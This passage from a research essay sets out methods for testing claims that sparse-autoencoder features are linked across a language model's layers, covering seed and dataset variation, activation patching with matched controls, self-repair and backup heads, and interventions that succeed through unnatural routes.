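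Researchers should also avoid scoring a method on what they trained it to do. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train the features at each layer to predict those at the next. On eight language models, this gave stronger correspondence between neighbouring layers than other methods did. As they acknowledge, their training objective partly rewards that correspondence, so they treat interventions and ablations as their main independent evidence. Scoring their links on a network with known ancestry would be a better test than either.

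Matching rules can also be tested very easily on a case where the correct answer is known. Li copied an SAE, kept every feature's direction, and shuffled the weights that determine when each feature fires. Each feature and its copy then had a cosine similarity of exactly 1, but no pair had nearly the same effect on the network's output. A rule that compares only the directions features write in would accept every pair.

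### 5. Vary the seed, threshold, token and dataset

If each of these four choices has three reasonable settings, there are 81 combinations. Changing one at a time needs only nine runs, but it can miss effects that appear only when two choices change together. The result should stay within the error allowed in step 1.

Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than an older kind of SAE that penalises total activation. The kind of SAE can also change a causal result. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that the feature for a given token can be causally necessary in one family of SAEs and redundant in another for the same model.

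*Where's the Plan?* (2026) shows why the choice of token position matters. To study how Qwen3 models plan a rhyme, researchers changed the last word of a line, such as "grief" to "pain", and patched activations layer by layer. Patching at that word worked in models with 4 billion parameters or more, but the effect of patching at the line break just after it stayed at noise level in all six models. Anyone who had tested only the line break might have concluded that no layer carried the rhyme.

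Repeating an experiment on more models does not replace changing the dataset, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*. They nudged either the early or the late layers of a model towards average activations and measured the damage to its predictions three tokens ahead. In all five models, predictions seemed to depend more on the early layers for solutions to maths problems than for encyclopedia text.

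But the effect came from blank spaces. Spaces made up 8–10% of the tokens the models had to predict in the maths text and under 3% in the encyclopedia. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space almost everywhere in the maths text, which raised their accuracy on spaces from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. This made the late layers seem less important for maths than they were. When Li and colleagues excluded spaces, the effect reversed in all three models they analysed in detail.

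### 6. Intervene in the real network

The nearest equivalent of a lineage barcode in a network is activation patching, which Henry also describes as the way to test whether a proposed layer matters causally. To test a link from negation at layer 5, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on "You never fail" and "You always fail", and save the activations.
2. Run the first sentence again, but replace the negation feature's activation at layer 5 with its value from the second sentence.
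3. Record how much each feature in the later layers changes.
4. Repeat the last two steps with matched directions in place of the negation feature.

If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in later feature $j$ after patching feature $i$, and $\Delta_{cj}$ is the change after patching matched direction $c$, the evidence for a link is the excess over the average of $K$ controls:

$$\text{excess}_{ij}=|\Delta_{ij}|-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}|\Delta_{cj}|$$

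Controls have to match the original intervention in the properties that could otherwise explain its effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses random sets of features that fire about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. In all 12 comparisons, removing the chosen features reduced the model's accuracy more than removing the control features did on average. The help-seeking study used random noise of equal size as a control. It also replaced an activation with itself, which should change nothing, so any change reveals an error in the code. In a test of ancestry, the controls must also match the original's overlap with the later feature's reading direction, a control that was missing in Gemma 2. The test must also avoid the circularity of Henry's ablation.

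Among thousands of later features, some will respond by chance. If a layer has 16,384 features and the cut-off wrongly passes 1% of unlinked features, about 164 will seem linked even if none are. The researcher should therefore find candidates on one set of texts and confirm them on another.

A patch is a worse marker than a barcode in several ways. *The development of single-cell lineage tracing technology and its application in immunotherapy* lists five requirements for a lineage marker: it should be harmless, inherited, detectable, specific and stable. A patch is easy to detect because a researcher can compare the two runs number by number. But it can disturb the network, later layers can cancel it, and its direction may overlap with unrelated features.

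### How a real link can stay hidden

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair in language models. When researchers removed one component, others compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports self-repair across many models, though it is usually incomplete.

In the best-studied case, GPT-2 small is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing all three changed the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. The three heads would therefore seem unimportant if ablation were the only test.

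A backup source can also hide an ancestry link. Suppose a feature at layer 10 switches on when its input exceeds 5. Its main source supplies 8, and a backup supplies 7 only if the main source is missing. Removing the main source leaves 7 and removing the backup leaves 8, so the feature stays on in both cases and neither test reveals a link. Removing both sources switches the feature off.

Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring how much the effect of removing a component grows once the main components are gone:

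$$\text{growth}=\text{effect with the main set removed}-\text{effect with the main set present}$$

Removing these three heads identified the known backup heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact network scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, scored 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads and not to damage in general.

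Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation. They argue that the compensating components were active all along, pushing against the main signal in proportion to its strength. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, where 1 is normal and 0 means that it no longer distinguishes the two answers, a component's contribution is

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

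Suppose own is 1 and $\gamma$ is −3. The component contributes −2 in the normal network and +1 once the signal is removed. In an ablation, it would appear to compensate for the missing signal, although it has only stopped counteracting that signal.

Removing only part of the signal can distinguish the two accounts. At half strength, the line predicts a contribution of −0.5, whereas a true backup might not react until the signal was almost gone. In four models, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at three strengths and used them to predict the contributions at two others, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. The team had selected components whose outputs related to truth or falsehood, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads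 they could test followed a line, so both explanations remain possible.

A single complete ablation is a poor test of whether a later feature depends on an earlier one. A researcher should try several ablation strengths, then look for backups and remove them together with the supposed ancestor. There is good evidence against the link only if the later feature still doesn't respond.

Parallel routes cause a similar problem even without any repair. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes corrupting an answer in Gemma 3 27B and then restoring the activation at one position. The model's stated confidence only partly recovered, because the corruption was still spreading through other positions and layers. A weak response at one site may therefore mean the site is one of several sources.

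### When a patch works by the wrong route

An intervention can also create a link that the network doesn't normally use. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), interventions often push activations outside their natural range, which can be harmless or harmful.

Liu and Chen (2026) measured this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention put the network in an unusual state. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

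The results were worst for distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it gives the desired answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of the successful patches worked mainly through the planted pathways when those pathways produced abnormal activity in individual neurons. Checking whether the patched activation looked natural did not help, because on this task patches that worked by the wrong route were often closer to natural activations than those that worked by the right one.

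Plain patching did much better. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found no successful swap of a whole activation that relied heavily on abnormal neurons. This is a good reason to prefer plain swaps between natural texts to optimised directions, but it doesn't prove that plain swaps are safe, because the test can miss successes that take the wrong route. It caught 80–94% of them when the planted pathways produced abnormal activity in individual neurons, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. Patching a single SAE feature carries some extra risk because it can put a natural value from one text into a context where that value would never occur.

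### A response is not an identity

Cells pass barcodes only to their descendants, whereas a patch can affect anything downstream. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, ran something close to a barcode experiment on Geneformer, a network trained on the gene activity of single cells. He removed 120 SAE features one at a time and recorded which features responded in all the later layers. On average, between 615 and 2,459 features responded, depending on the layer of the removed feature. (The paper's overall total of 52,116 links gives a lower average of about 434, so the counts probably use different filters.)

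If removing one feature affects hundreds of later features, they can't all represent the same concept as the one removed. For example, removing a DNA repair feature at layer 0 strongly affected a layer 6 feature for kinetochores, which help separate chromosomes when a cell divides. The second feature may depend on the first, but they represent different things. Likewise, changing the negation in GPT-2's input should affect sentiment at "fail", even though sentiment and negation are different concepts.

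A claim that two features are the same therefore also requires testing whether they fire on the same new texts and whether removing either has nearly the same effect on the output. When both features come from the same layer, comparing what each adds at that layer is a way to screen for similar removal effects that takes little compute. Li found that this comparison gave the wrong prediction for at most 1.3% of pairs. The removal test is less clear-cut for features from different layers, because the earlier feature can affect the output through layers that the later one never reaches.

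### What a pass licenses

A claim that passes all six steps is still limited to the model, texts and token tested. In the GPT-2 example, a researcher could say that the phrase's sentiment at "fail" first becomes readable at layer 7, give or take one layer, and depends at least partly on negation at layer 5. "At least partly" is necessary because of parallel routes. Passing wouldn't show that Llama works the same way, or that GPT-2 has no other representation of sentiment.

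A result that passes only some of the steps is still useful. Passing the first five supports claims about presence and order, but not about dependence. A method that scores well on ordering and badly on links, as in the example with eight concepts, can still support a published order. If the method draws similar trajectories through untrained networks, the researcher can't attribute the trajectories to learning.

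### What it costs and where to start

Training SAEs is one of the steps that uses the most GPU time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for each SAE on Gemma 2 2B. Training three seeds at all 26 layers would take 78 SAEs and 936 hours, or 39 days on one GPU. Three seeds at two neighbouring layers would take 72 hours and would be enough to estimate how many apparent births and deaths come from training noise.

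Patching is practical if it is selective. Kendiukhov used 24,776 forward passes for 120 features and 200 cells, which took 7.5 hours. Adding 100 matched controls for every feature would take about a month at that speed. Testing only nine claimed links, with 100 controls each on 200 texts, would take about 55 hours. Searching for backups and trying several strengths would take more time.

A small team could start without training anything. Using Henry's released activations, it could shuffle the labels, change the rule for choosing peaks and see which birth layers stay the same. A laptop is enough to simulate drift or run compiled networks like the one that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens. The Pythia developers publish the weights from before training, which makes an untrained control easy to run.

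The MindCraft claim would be a good first target, because testing it needs only forward passes on one model with 7 billion parameters. A team could run the threshold and synonym tests proposed earlier on that model and on a randomised copy, then decide whether the more demanding steps are worth running.
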